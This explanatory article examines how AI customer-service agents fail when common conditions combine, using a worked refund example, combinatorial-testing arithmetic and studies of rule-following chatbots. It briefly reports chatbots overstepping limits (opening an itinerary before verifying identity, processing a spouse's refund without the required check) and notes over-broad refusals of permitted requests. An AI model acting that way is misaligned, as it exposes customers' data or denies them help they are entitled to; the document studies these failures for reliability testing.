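# Rare combinations of ordinary conditions as a source of AI agent failures

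## What is a rare combination of ordinary conditions?

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that carries out a task by calling software tools. To handle a return, for example, an agent looks up the order, reads the shop's policy, calculates the refund and issues it. Companies already sell agents for this job. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) covers one example from Amazon's cloud-computing arm.

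An agent like this may process thousands of discounted orders, foreign payments and split shipments without a mistake, and still get the refund wrong when a single order has all of those features. Engineers saw the same pattern in ordinary software long before language models existed. A *condition* is one feature of a request that may be present or absent, or take one of a few values, such as the order arriving in several parcels or the customer paying in dollars. A *combination* is two or more conditions in the same request. An *interaction failure* occurs when an agent handles each condition correctly alone but fails when they occur together.

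### A worked return

A customer bought three items from a shop for 60, 50 and 40 euros, and a 20% promotion reduced the total from 150 to 120 euros. The customer paid with a dollar card, which was charged 132 dollars at that day's rate of 1.10 dollars per euro. The order arrived in two parcels, the first 35 days ago and the second 20 days ago. Since the purchase, the promotion has expired and the rate has risen to 1.20. The shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery. The customer is now returning the 60-euro item, and the agent has to work out how much to refund.

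The refund could be 48 euros, because the customer paid 60 euros less 20% for the item. But the shop could also base the refund on the items that the customer keeps. Those cost 50 + 40 = 90 euros at today's prices, and the customer has paid 120 euros, so the refund would be 30 euros. Shops have a reason to like this method, because it stops people from adding items to qualify for a discount and then returning them.

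Next comes the currency. The agent can convert at the rate on the day of purchase or at the rate on the day of the refund, which turns two answers into four:

| How the shop prices the return | In euros | At the old rate (1.10) | At the new rate (1.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale-day price of the returned item | 48 | $52.80 | $57.60 |
| Amount paid, less today's price of the kept items | 30 | $33.00 | $36.00 |

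The return window may rule out all four. If the 30 days run from the first delivery, the window closed five days ago and the shop owes nothing. If they run from the last delivery, the customer has ten days left. If each item has its own 30-day window, the answer depends on which parcel held the 60-euro item.

So the same return has five defensible answers, from nothing to 57.60 dollars, each with sound arithmetic. Each rule (refund what the customer paid, refund to the original card, accept returns for 30 days after delivery) is clear when only one of these complications is present, but none of them determines which answer is correct here.

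The two pricing methods give different refunds only when the return is partial and the promotion has expired. If the promotion were still running, the kept items would cost 72 euros today, and both methods would give a refund of 120 − 72 = 48 euros. If the promotion had expired but the customer returned the whole order, there would be no kept items to re-price, and both methods would give 120 euros. Similarly, the dispute about currency requires a dollar card and an exchange rate that has moved, and the dispute about the window requires two deliveries and a request that falls between their deadlines.

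A tester who tries partial returns while the promotion is running will see 48 euros every time and cannot tell which pricing method the agent uses, because the two methods give different results only when the conditions occur in combination.

Suppose the shop now specifies in writing that refunds use the sale-day price and the original exchange rate, and that the return window starts at the last delivery. The correct refund is then 52.80 dollars. An agent has an interaction failure if it refunds 57.60 dollars here but handles partial returns, dollar refunds and two-parcel orders correctly whenever each occurs alone.

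### Common parts, rare whole

In a rare combination of ordinary conditions, each condition is common but they seldom occur together, and an agent that can handle each one correctly on its own may still mishandle the combination.

Each of these conditions is common on its own. Shoppers had returned 14% of their November and December 2025 purchases by early January, according to figures from Salesforce, a software company that sells AI agents, cited in RetailWire's *Did Holiday 2025 Mark a Shift Into the 'Agentic Shopping' Retail Era?* (2026). Promotions expire all the time, and exchange rates move every day.

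"Rare" here means rare per request. Combinations of ordinary conditions are rare mostly because the probabilities of the conditions multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a partial return, a lapsed promotion, a foreign card and a split delivery each occur independently in one return out of ten. All four then occur together in one return out of 10,000. A tester who goes through 1,000 past returns has roughly a 10% chance of seeing at least one such return. But an agent that handles many requests can still meet the combination regularly. A shop that takes back 500,000 items a year, one per request, will get about 50 such returns, or one a week.

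Assuming that these conditions are independent is also optimistic. A big sale brings larger orders, which are more likely to need several parcels, and the discount ends for everybody on the same night. The difficult returns would then arrive together some weeks later. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) raise the same worry about self-driving cars. They note that a blizzard or a holiday affects many vehicles at once, so one hidden defect can cause many losses before anybody has time to repair it.

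Requests that combine several conditions are common. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, labelled 1,000 cases from deployed chatbots and found that 47.6% involved more than one of the organisation's policies. But any particular combination is rare, and the number of possible combinations grows so fast with the number of conditions that most of them never come up in testing.

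The remaining mark, which causes the failures, is that the right response to the combination can't be worked out from its parts alone. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, gives an example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Any training set for a self-driving car contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and go. If a construction worker is holding a movable pole with the same sign on it, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. Koopman points out that a car can recognise all three objects perfectly and still do the wrong thing, because the right behaviour depends on how the objects are related.

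The same is true of text. *RuleWeaver* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning from written rules, includes cases in which language models apply individual rules plausibly but fail to carry the conclusion of one rule into the next. Liu and colleagues check for interaction failures in chatbots by splitting a request into versions that each involve one policy. They attribute a failure to the combination only if the chatbot gets every one of those versions right.

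A request with one strange value is easier to detect than a rare combination of ordinary ones. For example, a customer might want to return an item that the shop has never sold, or give a delivery date in the year 2062. The agent may well mishandle that request, but a reviewer who skims the log will notice the strange value, and a simple check on the product code or the date will catch it. In the worked example of a return, however, the discount, currency, parcel count and dates are all values that the shop handles every day, so a check that tests one field at a time passes every field.

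Fögen and Lichter (2018), in *A Case Study on Robustness Fault Characteristics for Combinatorial Testing*, make a related distinction using an online checkout. Suppose the shop requires a minimum order of 25 dollars and refuses payment by bill for orders above 300 dollars. An order of 1 dollar is invalid on its own. An order of 500 dollars and payment by bill are each valid, but not together. This checkout is in one respect easier than the return in the worked example, because someone foresaw the combination and wrote a rule for it.

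### Edge cases and corner cases

Some safety engineers, mostly in automated driving, call a single rare condition an *edge case* and a rare combination of conditions a *corner case*. BSI's *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), a vocabulary from the British standards body, defines a corner case as a "rare but plausible combination of two or more independent parameter values" and an edge case as one rare but plausible value. In *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues give exceptionally low visibility as an example of an edge case, and moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and sudden braking occurring together as an example of a corner case.

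In practice, people use these terms much more loosely than the definitions suggest. Rahmani and colleagues report that the literature often treats them as interchangeable, and their own survey of "edge cases" covers both. The BSI vocabulary is also inconsistent. Its note under "edge case" describes a corner case as a combination of *rare values*, which differs from a rare combination of ordinary values and would exclude the worked return. The earliest wording in the version history of BSI's *Corner case* (2020) comes closest to the phenomenon. It describes values that are each within the system's capabilities but together make a rare condition that challenges those capabilities.

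That early wording mentions the system, while the later ones mention only the scenario. For Koopman, Kane and Black, an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway together make a corner case, because each is a normal condition. They make an edge case only if the combination is infrequent and also brings something new that the car cannot handle without special design work. One can therefore identify a corner case from the road alone, but has to know the car to identify an edge case in this sense. Similarly, the combination is part of the request an agent receives, but whether there is an interaction failure depends on how that agent handles it. Two agents can receive the same awkward return and only one of them fail.

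### The ventilator

The best-known example of an interaction failure comes from medical device software. In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, Wallace and Kuhn (2001) reviewed devices that manufacturers in the United States had recalled between 1983 and 1997 because of software problems. None of the failures had caused a death or serious injury. One vendor reported that its ventilator could fail when the altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and the total flow was below 2.2 litres per minute.

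Zero metres is sea level, an ordinary altitude for a hospital, and the low flow was a setting that the machine offered. The fault occurred only when the two were combined. A careful tester could run the ventilator at every altitude setting with the flow at 5 litres per minute, and then at every flow rate with the altitude at 1,000 metres. The ventilator would pass every test, and each setting of both controls would have been tried at least once, but the tester would not have tried zero metres with the low flow.

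Other recalls in the same study show how such faults differ from simpler ones. One device displayed the wrong kind of warning if the user attached old electrodes, and a single test with old electrodes would have revealed it. A fault in an infusion pump was harder to find because it needed two conditions. Part of the display stopped updating if the pump delivered a bolus (a dose given all at once) while running in body-weight mode. The most complex report described an error that could occur when the pump had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's time setting, and the battery was charged. Each of these four conditions is ordinary. Faults that need so many conditions are the exception, and most software failures take only one or two, according to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from NIST, the US standards institute where Wallace and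 Kuhn did their study.

A ventilator should clearly keep working at sea level with a low flow, but the correct refund is undefined until the shop decides what it should be. Wallace and Kuhn met a version of this problem when they tried to sort failures by cause. When two events coincided and a device misbehaved, the developers might never have specified that the events could coincide, the design might have overlooked the possibility, or the code might have been wrong. The recall reports seldom contained enough detail to tell which, so Wallace and Kuhn classified most such cases as faulty logic.

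A wrong refund doesn't by itself show what went wrong. The agent may have misapplied a policy that covers the case, or the policy may not cover it and the agent may have picked one of five possible answers without telling anyone. A more capable model could well avoid the first mistake. When the policy doesn't cover the case, reading it more carefully won't supply the answer, and someone at the shop has to choose one.

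## Why can nobody test every combination?

Suppose a shop lists 20 conditions that can complicate a return, such as an expired promotion, payment in a foreign currency, an order that came in several parcels, or an item that was a gift. Each condition is present in 5% of requests. Assume for now that they are independent, meaning that the presence of one doesn't make any other more or less likely.

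A full combination specifies, for each of the 20 conditions, whether it is present. One condition allows two possibilities, a second doubles them to four, and twenty allow 2^20 = 1,048,576. Running all of them is called *exhaustive testing*. Small groups of conditions are far less numerous. There are (20 × 19) / 2 = 190 pairs and (20 × 19 × 18) / 6 = 1,140 triples. The gap widens quickly as the list gets longer:

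| | 20 conditions | 40 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of conditions | 190 | 780 |
| Triples of conditions | 1,140 | 9,880 |
| Full combinations | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion |

The number of pairs and triples grows much more slowly than the number of full combinations, so testers can use covering arrays. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* describes these as test sets that contain every small group of values but not every full combination.

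Real systems often have more than 20 conditions, or more than two values for each. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in the NIST guide *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, count 17 billion settings for a control panel with 34 on/off switches. An earlier article with the same title, by Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), describes a system of 20 sensors with ten possible readings each. Testing all 10^20 combinations would take billions of years. The shop's list would grow in the same way if "foreign currency" became a choice among ten currencies.

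### Rare triples, common requests

Any three given conditions, such as an expired promotion, a foreign currency and a split shipment, occur together in 1 in 8,000 requests (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). But 26% of requests contain at least two of the 20 conditions, and 7.5% contain at least three.

The chance that a request has none of the conditions is 0.95^20, or 35.8%. The chance that it has exactly one is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19, or 37.7%. That leaves 26.4% of requests with two or more. Of all requests, 18.9% have exactly two, which leaves 7.5% with three or more.

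Each combination of three conditions is rare, but there are 1,140 of them. In a shop with 500,000 returns a year, about 100 returns a day have at least three of the conditions.

One could object that most of the million combinations are too rare to matter. On average, they have ten conditions present, and the chance that a request has ten or more is roughly one in 90 million. A tester could run only the 6,196 combinations with four conditions or fewer, which account for 99.7% of requests.

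This objection is a good one for 20 conditions, but it weakens quickly as the list grows. With 40 conditions at the same 5%, a typical request has more of them and many more combinations are possible, so covering the same 99.7% of requests means testing about 4.6 million combinations.

### What a pilot misses

Instead of listing combinations, the shop could run a pilot in which the agent handles real requests under supervision. Suppose the pilot covers 2,000 requests. Each request has a 1 in 8,000 chance of containing a given triple, so the chance that the triple never appears in the pilot is (7,999/8,000)^2,000, or about 78%. On average, about 890 of the 1,140 triples would never appear.

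In the same pilot, each of the 190 pairs appears five times on average, and only about one is likely to be missing. A team that checks which pairs have come up could conclude that the pilot was thorough, although it contained only about 330 of the 1,048,576 full combinations. After launch, about 6% of requests will contain at least one triple that the pilot never included.

A longer pilot helps, but slowly. It takes about 24,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing one particular triple, and roughly 80,000 to have the same chance of seeing all of them. Kuhn and colleagues describe ordinary software that has had the equivalent of a short pilot. It works for months, then usage jumps, and new customers' account records contain an "oddball combination of values" that triggers a failure nobody had seen.

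### When conditions go together

Real conditions are rarely independent. A customer who pays in a foreign currency often lives abroad, so the order is also more likely to involve cross-border tax. Suppose that each of these conditions is still present in 5% of requests, but that 80% of the requests with a foreign currency also involve the tax:

| | If independent | If correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25% | 4% |
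| Foreign currency only | 4.75% | 1% |
| Cross-border tax only | 4.75% | 1% |
| Neither | 90.25% | 94% |

Foreign currency and cross-border tax now occur together 16 times as often. If an expired promotion remains independent of both, all three occur together in 1 request in 500 instead of 1 in 8,000. A pilot of 2,000 requests would probably include that combination several times.

The exceptions become harder to find. A tourist who pays with a dollar card and collects the goods in the shop has a foreign currency but no cross-border tax. That combination has fallen from 4.75% of requests to 1%. The same combination with an expired promotion and a split order has fallen from about 1 in 8,400 requests to 1 in 40,000. An agent that wrongly adds cross-border tax whenever the currency is foreign would be right four times out of five, so testing on past requests would be unlikely to expose it.

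A big sale also makes many conditions more common at once. Suppose half of the year's requests come from a busy period, when each of the 20 conditions is present in 8% of requests, and the other half from a quiet period, when each is present in 2%. The average is still 5%, but 11% of requests have at least three conditions, compared with 7.5% if the rate were 5% all year. Most of these requests arrive in the busy period.

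The number of triples a pilot misses depends heavily on when it runs. A pilot of 2,000 requests in the quiet period has a 98% chance of missing any given triple, so about 1,120 of the 1,140 triples never appear. The same pilot in the busy period would miss about 410. Teams have reason to choose the quiet period, because mistakes affect fewer customers then and staff have time to supervise.

Some combinations can't occur. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019) notes that combinatorial testing traditionally assumes that parameters are independent, although real programs usually have constraints between them. In the shop, for example, an item can't be both unopened and damaged by use. A rule that forbids two conditions from occurring together removes a quarter of all full combinations. Five such rules with no conditions in common reduce the 1,048,576 combinations to 248,832.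 With 40 conditions, ten such rules still leave about 62 billion.

Rules about which settings can be combined reduce the number of possible configurations, but sometimes not by much. In *Exploiting Constraint Solving History to Construct Interaction Test Suites*, Cohen, Dwyer and Shi modelled the part of the GCC compiler that makes programs run faster. It has 199 settings and 4.6 × 10^61 configurations, and 40 rules exclude only about 25% of them.

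In JHipster, a program that generates web applications, by contrast, most of the options are alternatives to one another, such as different types of database. *Test them all, is it worth it?* (Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues, 2017) identifies 48 options. Switching each one on or off freely would give 281 trillion configurations, but because so many options exclude each other, only 162,508 are valid. The conditions of a return are more like GCC's settings, because most of them can occur alongside most of the others.

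### Order, history, wording and chance

An agent's result can depend on the order in which things happen, as well as on which conditions a test includes. Suppose a customer has a 110-euro order and a voucher for 10 euros off any order above 100 euros. If the customer cancels a 20-euro item first, the total is 90 euros and the voucher no longer applies. If the customer uses the voucher first and the shop doesn't withdraw the discount after the cancellation, the total is 80 euros.

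With a third event, such as a price adjustment, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders. Kuhn and colleagues point out that six events have 720 orders and ten have 3,628,800. Here too, some orders are impossible. Kuhn and colleagues describe a test procedure for a laptop with several attached devices, in which eight steps had 40,320 orders. About 7,000 remained after they removed the invalid and redundant ones, still too many for people who had to plug in the devices by hand.

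The agent's own earlier actions also affect how it handles a new request. If it refunded one item last week, it can refund less today. If that refund was wrong, today's calculation starts from a wrong balance, even though the new request looks ordinary. For this reason, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) treats the agent's whole path through its tools and memory as the thing to test, and notes that the number of reachable paths grows rapidly with task length. An agent that chooses among ten tools has 100 possible sequences of two calls, but 100 million sequences of eight. Most of those sequences would be pointless, but a tester can't know in advance which ones the agent will try. The models in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software tasks, averaged between 2.09 and 7.68 tool calls per task.

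Customers also phrase the same request in different ways. An ordinary returns form gives the software a ticked box, whereas an agent may receive "the blue one doesn't fit, can I have my money back?" *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reworded each test task in five ways without changing its meaning. Many models remained sensitive to the wording, though the size of the effect varied substantially between models.

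Finally, one run isn't enough to tell whether an agent can handle a request. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times with identical wording. For models with an adjustable temperature, the setting that controls deliberate randomness in the output, they set it to zero. They attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding differences and server load. Across all 15 models, agents often solved a task in some runs but not in others.

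An agent that mishandles a combination in one run out of five has an 80% chance of passing a single test and a 33% chance of passing five in a row. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore recommends repeated runs, and more of them where results vary or mistakes are serious. A handful of runs may still be too few, as *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found when it tried to measure the variation in coding agents' results.

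### Time and money

Halin and colleagues show how much work exhaustive testing takes when it is possible. They left out some of JHipster's valid configurations, including those that needed a proprietary database, and tested the other 26,256. Two people spent four months building the test system. Testing then took 80 machines four nights, or 4,376 hours of computing time, at about ten minutes per configuration. It found that 35.7% of the configurations failed. JHipster's developers routinely tested 12 configurations, and those tests had not revealed the faults.

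An estimate for the shop's agent needs a price and a duration for each run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives a median cost of $0.44 per task for simulated airline customer service, with a range from $0.01 to $3.61 depending on the agent. The estimate assumes 30 seconds per run, which is within the range of average model response times reported in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, from 5.86 to 84.96 seconds. If each combination is tested with five wordings, six orders of events and five repeats to allow for the other sources of variation, it needs 150 runs.

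| What the shop tests | Runs | Cost | Time, one run after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations of 20 conditions, once each | 1 million | $461,000 | 1 year |
| All combinations of 20 conditions, 150 runs each | 157 million | $69 million | 150 years |
| The 6,196 combinations with four conditions or fewer, 150 runs each | 929,400 | $409,000 | 11 months |
| All combinations of 40 conditions, once each | 1.1 trillion | $484 billion | 1 million years |

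Time is a smaller problem than cost, since the shop can run many copies of the agent at once. A hundred copies would test the 6,196 combinations in a little over three days, for the same $409,000. A large retailer could afford that, though it might have to pay again whenever it changed the model or the returns policy. Cheaper models would help, but at one cent per run, testing every combination of 40 conditions would still cost $11 billion.

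These sums are far above what researchers usually spend on testing agents. According to Ndzomga, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard is one of the most comprehensive comparisons of agents, and it cost about $40,000 to run nine sets of tasks only once for each pairing of a model and the software around it. The sets are also small. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) builds on a customer-service benchmark that has 50 tasks for an airline, 114 for a retailer and 114 for a telecom company.

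The table also leaves out the cost of deciding what the right answers are. *A Matter of TASTE* uses language models to write and check new tasks for about $2.50 each, so the 6,196 combinations would cost about $15,500. But answer keys can be wrong even in small, widely used test sets. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in an earlier customer-service benchmark because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. And a case like the return in the worked example has no answer key until the shop decides its policy.

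## Do agents fail more often when conditions meet, and why?

Each requirement in a request is another chance for an agent to fail, so agents fail more often on requests with more requirements, even if the requirements don't affect one another. This is called *compounding*. Suppose an agent gets each requirement wrong 3% of the time, independently of the others. It gets both requirements right in 0.97 × 0.97 = 94.1% of requests that have two, so it fails 5.9% of them. It fails 8.7% of requests with three requirements and 26% of requests with ten.

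None of these are interaction failures. Testing one requirement at a time would have revealed the 3%, and the shop could have calculated the rest. A study shows interaction only if it finds more errors on the combination than the error rates on its parts predict.

If nothing new goes wrong when three requirements meet, every failure comes from at least one of the three, so the agent can fail at most 3 + 3 + 3 = 9% of the requests, whether or not the failures are independent. It reaches 9% only if it never fails two requirements in the same request.

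### Gaps that compounding can explain

In many tests, agents have high success rates on single steps and much lower ones on whole tasks. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test of administrative work in healthcare, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 completed 89.7% of the subtasks but only 51.9% of the tasks. An agent with an 89.7% chance of completing each of six independent subtasks will complete all six 52% of the time. If a typical task has about six subtasks, this compounding accounts for the whole gap.

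Another version of the agent, which worked from screenshots, completed 78.4% of the subtasks and 36.3% of the tasks. If each task had six subtasks, as assumed above, and they failed independently, it would have completed only 23% of the tasks, so its errors were concentrated in fewer tasks. That can happen when an early mistake spoils the steps after it. *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is a frequent problem for small open models. Such a cascade isn't evidence of interaction, because it adds wrong steps to a task that has already failed and doesn't make more tasks fail.

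*SkillCraft* (2026) tested agents that save a sequence of tool calls and reuse it later. The saved sequences ran successfully more than 95% of the time, but they were less reliable when one sequence called another. *SkillCraft* attributes this to errors compounding across the nested steps.

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers and concluded that skill at the parts of a task doesn't reliably carry over to the whole. One of their examples is a 2024 travel-planning test in which GPT-4 produced an acceptable itinerary 0.6% of the time, although it met individual constraints far more often. An agent that met each of ten independent constraints 60% of the time would also meet all ten about 0.6% of the time. The low score could therefore mean that the constraints interfered with each other, or just that there were many of them.

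### Thirty simulated companies

Testing the same requirements alone and together can separate the two explanations. Liu and colleagues did this in June 2026 with COPAL, a framework that generates customer requests that fall under several of an organisation's written rules at once.

The researchers created 30 simulated companies in 30 industries, with 882 rules between them, and used COPAL to produce 900 requests. Of these, 397 involved two rules, 497 involved three and 6 involved five. Nine language models each answered every request as the company's chatbot, with the full list of rules in their instructions. Another model marked each reply against a list of what it had to include and avoid.

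In one of their examples, a customer with diabetes asks the chatbot what to choose for lunch. One rule lets the chatbot describe a product's ingredients and nutrition facts, and another forbids personalised medical advice. The chatbot should give the nutrition facts without recommending a lunch for the customer's condition. It fails if it gives the advice or refuses to answer at all.

Liu and colleagues also tested five of the models on 2,315 single-rule versions of the requests, which kept the company and the topic but removed whatever made the other rules apply. The models got between 2.4% and 4.2% of these wrong, compared with between 15.9% and 49.3% of the original requests.

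The average error was 2.98% on single rules and 31.11% on combined ones. Compounding predicts much less:

| | Predicted by compounding | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with two rules | 5.9% | 31.4% |
| Requests with three rules | 8.7% | 31.1% |

All five models failed more often on the combined requests than compounding single-rule errors can explain. The requests involve 2.57 rules on average, so even the model with the highest single-rule error rate, 4.2%, could fail at most about 11% of them through compounding. The lowest failure rate on the combined requests was 15.9%.

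Requests with three rules failed about as often as requests with two. Under compounding, they should have failed more often, because a third rule gives the model another chance to fail. Length didn't explain the failures either, since the error rate was 29.3% for the shortest quarter of the requests and 30.7% for the longest.

Liu and colleagues also tried requests involving several rules that don't affect one another. The models got only 1.33% of these wrong, so having several rules isn't enough to cause the failures. But that error rate is lower than the rate on single rules, so these control requests may have been easier in other ways too.

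Depending on the model, between 13.6% and 43.3% of the combined requests failed even though the model had answered each version with only one rule correctly. These look like interaction failures, but some happened by chance, because a model's answers vary from run to run. A model with the average single-rule error and no interaction could show a rate of up to about 7% in this test, roughly half the lowest observed rate.

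### How the rules conflict

COPAL doesn't combine rules at random. A company with 29 rules has 406 possible pairs, most of which no single request would bring together. COPAL selected about eight combinations per company and wrote several requests for each. All of them follow one of four patterns:

| Pattern | What the chatbot should do | Error, best to worst of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Scope restriction | Answer the permitted part of the request and leave out the rest | 13.2% to 46.4% |
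| Prerequisite gating | Check a condition first, such as the customer's identity, and then help | 17.9% to 57.0% |
| Selective disclosure | Reveal some details of a record and withhold others | 13.1% to 50.9% |
| Workflow transfer | Stop and hand the customer over to the right channel | 17.0% to 53.3% |

Seven of the nine models did worst on prerequisite gating. In one case, a chatbot opened a customer's itinerary and triggered a notification before verifying the customer's identity. In a case of workflow transfer, a passenger's spouse asked for a refund, and the chatbot carried on with it when it should have required a check specific to the passenger and passed the case to staff.

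The chatbots usually followed one of the rules and broke another. In the itinerary case, the chatbot was supposed to help with the itinerary and check identity, but it skipped the identity check. A model can also make the opposite error, applying a prohibition so broadly that it refuses the part of the request that another rule allows.

### How much of the error comes from the test

COPAL's requests are not typical of what customers ask. A language model wrote them under instructions to make each rule easy to follow on its own, but to try to get the chatbot to follow one rule and miss another. The instructions suggested adding time pressure or leaving it unclear whether the customer had authorisation.

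Liu and colleagues measured how much this mattered. They had requests written in four ways, selected 360 of each kind, and ran them on two models:

| What the request writer received | Error |
|---|---|
| The company's rules | 4.03% |
| The rules, broken down into when they apply, to what, and with what effect | 7.50% |
| COPAL's selected combinations | 10.69% |
| COPAL's selected combinations and a particular mistake to aim for | 31.94% |

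When the writer was given only the rules and told to write realistic requests involving several of those rules, the models did about as well as on single rules. COPAL's choice of combinations raised the error to 10.69%. If the two models had the average single-rule error, the compounding of single-rule errors would account for about 7 points of that. Most of the excess error appeared only when the writer was also trying to cause a particular mistake.

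The single-rule versions may have been less tempting than the originals, because the writer may have removed some of the pressure along with the circumstances that triggered the other rules. A fairer comparison would include the same hurry and unclear authorisation in the single-rule versions. Until someone runs that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the combination and how much from the pressure.

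This doesn't make the result an artefact, because the same conditions can occur together in real requests. A customer whose spouse needs a refund today is in a hurry and has unclear authorisation, and the pressure to help arises naturally. The study gives good evidence that models can follow rules separately and still fail when those rules conflict. But it doesn't show that a company's own chatbot would fail a third of requests that involve several rules. The measured error rate also depends on which language model marks the answers, and ranged from 33% to 70% on the same sample.

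Liu and colleagues also sent 30 combined requests to each of three public chatbots, run by Tampa, Denver and Seabrook. The chatbots answered 44 of the 90 incorrectly. Deployed systems can therefore fail in the same way, but these requests were also chosen to be difficult and had no single-rule versions for comparison.

### What happened with real customers

The 1,000 exchanges that Liu and colleagues took from one company's deployed chatbots give evidence about ordinary requests. The labels also record whether the chatbot's answer was wrong:

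| Policies that applied | Exchanges | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None clearly | 183 | 4 | 2.2% |
| One | 341 | 32 | 9.4% |
| More than one | 476 | 138 | 29.0% |

Exchanges where several policies applied accounted for 79.3% of the errors. No one wrote the requests in the audit to trick a chatbot, so the main objection to the simulated companies does not apply to it.

However, it can't rule out compounding. With a 9.4% error rate per policy, two independent policies would give 18%, three 26% and four 33%. The observed 29.0% is too high for compounding alone if most of these exchanges involved two policies, but not if they typically involved three or four. The labels record only that there was more than one.

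The comparison also doesn't control for difficulty. Customers with complicated problems probably write longer and vaguer messages, and the policies that tend to apply together may be the harder ones. COPAL's single-rule versions deal with this by keeping the topic fixed, which the audit couldn't do. Each study therefore makes up for a weakness in the other, but neither shows how often interaction failures occur in ordinary use.

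Neither study shows whether a chatbot does worse on rare combinations than on common ones. Requests under several policies were routine at that company, and Liu and colleagues didn't sort combinations by how often they occur.

### Newer models and agents with tools

COPAL's chatbots could only write replies and couldn't look up an order or issue a refund. Newer models have since succeeded the strongest of them, GPT-5.5.

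*CRM-Agent-Bench* covers newer models that use tools. Across 16 runs of 555 tasks each, failures ranged from 91 (16%) for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 198 (36%) for the weakest models. In every run, the most common failure was taking the wrong action. But the paper sorts failures by type, not by the number of conditions in the task, so its results can't be used to separate interaction from compounding.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, come closer. They studied a small open model, Gemma 4 12B, as a customer-service agent for a simulated airline and a simulated retailer. They labelled each task with the policy points and customer behaviours it involved, about eight per task. If an agent handled each of eight correctly 95% of the time, and errors were independent, it would complete 66% of the tasks. Gemma completed 67.5% of the airline tasks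 when its instructions included the whole policy.

Some tasks contain several requests from the same customer. Gemma completed 39.7% of the 17 airline tasks of this kind, which implies that it completed about 82% of the other 33. If each request independently had an 82% chance of success, the typical task would need four or five requests to lower the completion rate to 39.7%. For the retailer, the rates are 56.0% and about 83%, and three requests would be enough. The airline results are weak evidence that tasks with several requests fail more often than this calculation predicts, but those tasks may also contain harder requests.

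Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence with ten tasks about airline baggage, because they recorded which parts of the policy each agent had read before it acted. The tasks also show one cause of interaction failures.

### The rule is in another section

Zhang and colleagues split the airline's policy into a general document and one for each kind of action (booking, changing, cancelling and compensating). The agent had to load the documents it needed. Developers often build agents this way because a large company's policies may be too long to include in every conversation.

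The airline's policy gives the free baggage allowance in the section on booking. An agent that books a new flight with bags will load that section anyway, and an agent that changes a flight without touching the bags doesn't need it. Only a request that combines a change with extra bags requires the agent to look for the allowance in a section that seems to be about something else.

In one of the failures, a customer wanted four bags on a reservation, all free under the policy. Gemma had loaded the section on changes but not the one on booking. It counted two of the bags as extra and charged the customer $100.

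Zhang and colleagues ran each of the ten tasks four times. Three much stronger models, set to a low level of reasoning effort, had the same problem:

| Agent | Successes after loading the booking section | Successes without loading it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6 of 12 | 0 of 28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 13 of 14 | 4 of 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17 of 23 | 4 of 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 of 13 | 8 of 27 |

Taken together, the three stronger models succeeded 82% of the time when they had loaded the booking section and 23% of the time when they hadn't. They could apply the rule, but in more than half of the conversations they never read it.

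The agents chose what to load, so the conversations in which they loaded the booking section may have been easier for some other reason. Two other results make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Splitting the retailer's policy, whose sections are self-contained, hardly changed Gemma's score (73.2% before and 72.6% after), whereas splitting the airline's policy lowered it from 67.5% to 56.0%. And after the system copied the allowance formula into the section on changes, Gemma succeeded in 6 of the 24 conversations in which it didn't load the booking section, compared with none of 28 before.

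The instructions also contributed to the failures. They called for picking the most specific document and loading one at a time, which is sensible when a request has only one complication. But even with the complete policy in view, Gemma succeeded in only 18 of the 40 baggage conversations, so the missing section was only part of the problem.

### Nobody wrote a rule for the joint case

The agent in the baggage example didn't find an existing rule, whereas in the worked refund example there was no rule until the shop chose one. People usually write policies one topic at a time, and those policies can cover each topic completely but still leave combinations of topics undefined.

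*A Policy Profile for Croissant* (2026), a proposal for attaching usage policies to datasets, describes how this happens when two parties write the policies. The dataset's owner decides what people may do with the data, and the agent's operator decides what the agent may do. Both policies apply when the agent requests the data. But the owner's policy isn't enough to determine whether the agent is acting within its authority, and the operator's isn't enough to determine whether this use of the data is allowed, so improving only one of them doesn't solve the problem.

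When several policies apply to the same action, someone has to decide how to combine them, and that decision can determine the outcome. *AESP* (2026), a design for a system through which AI agents make payments, approves a payment if any applicable policy permits it. Suppose a company has one policy for daily purchases with a limit of 100 dollars and another for emergencies with a limit of 1,000 dollars, and both apply to a payment of 500 dollars. *AESP* would approve the payment, but a system that required every applicable policy to permit a payment would refuse it under the same two policies. *AESP* makes the person in charge responsible for avoiding policies that are too broad.

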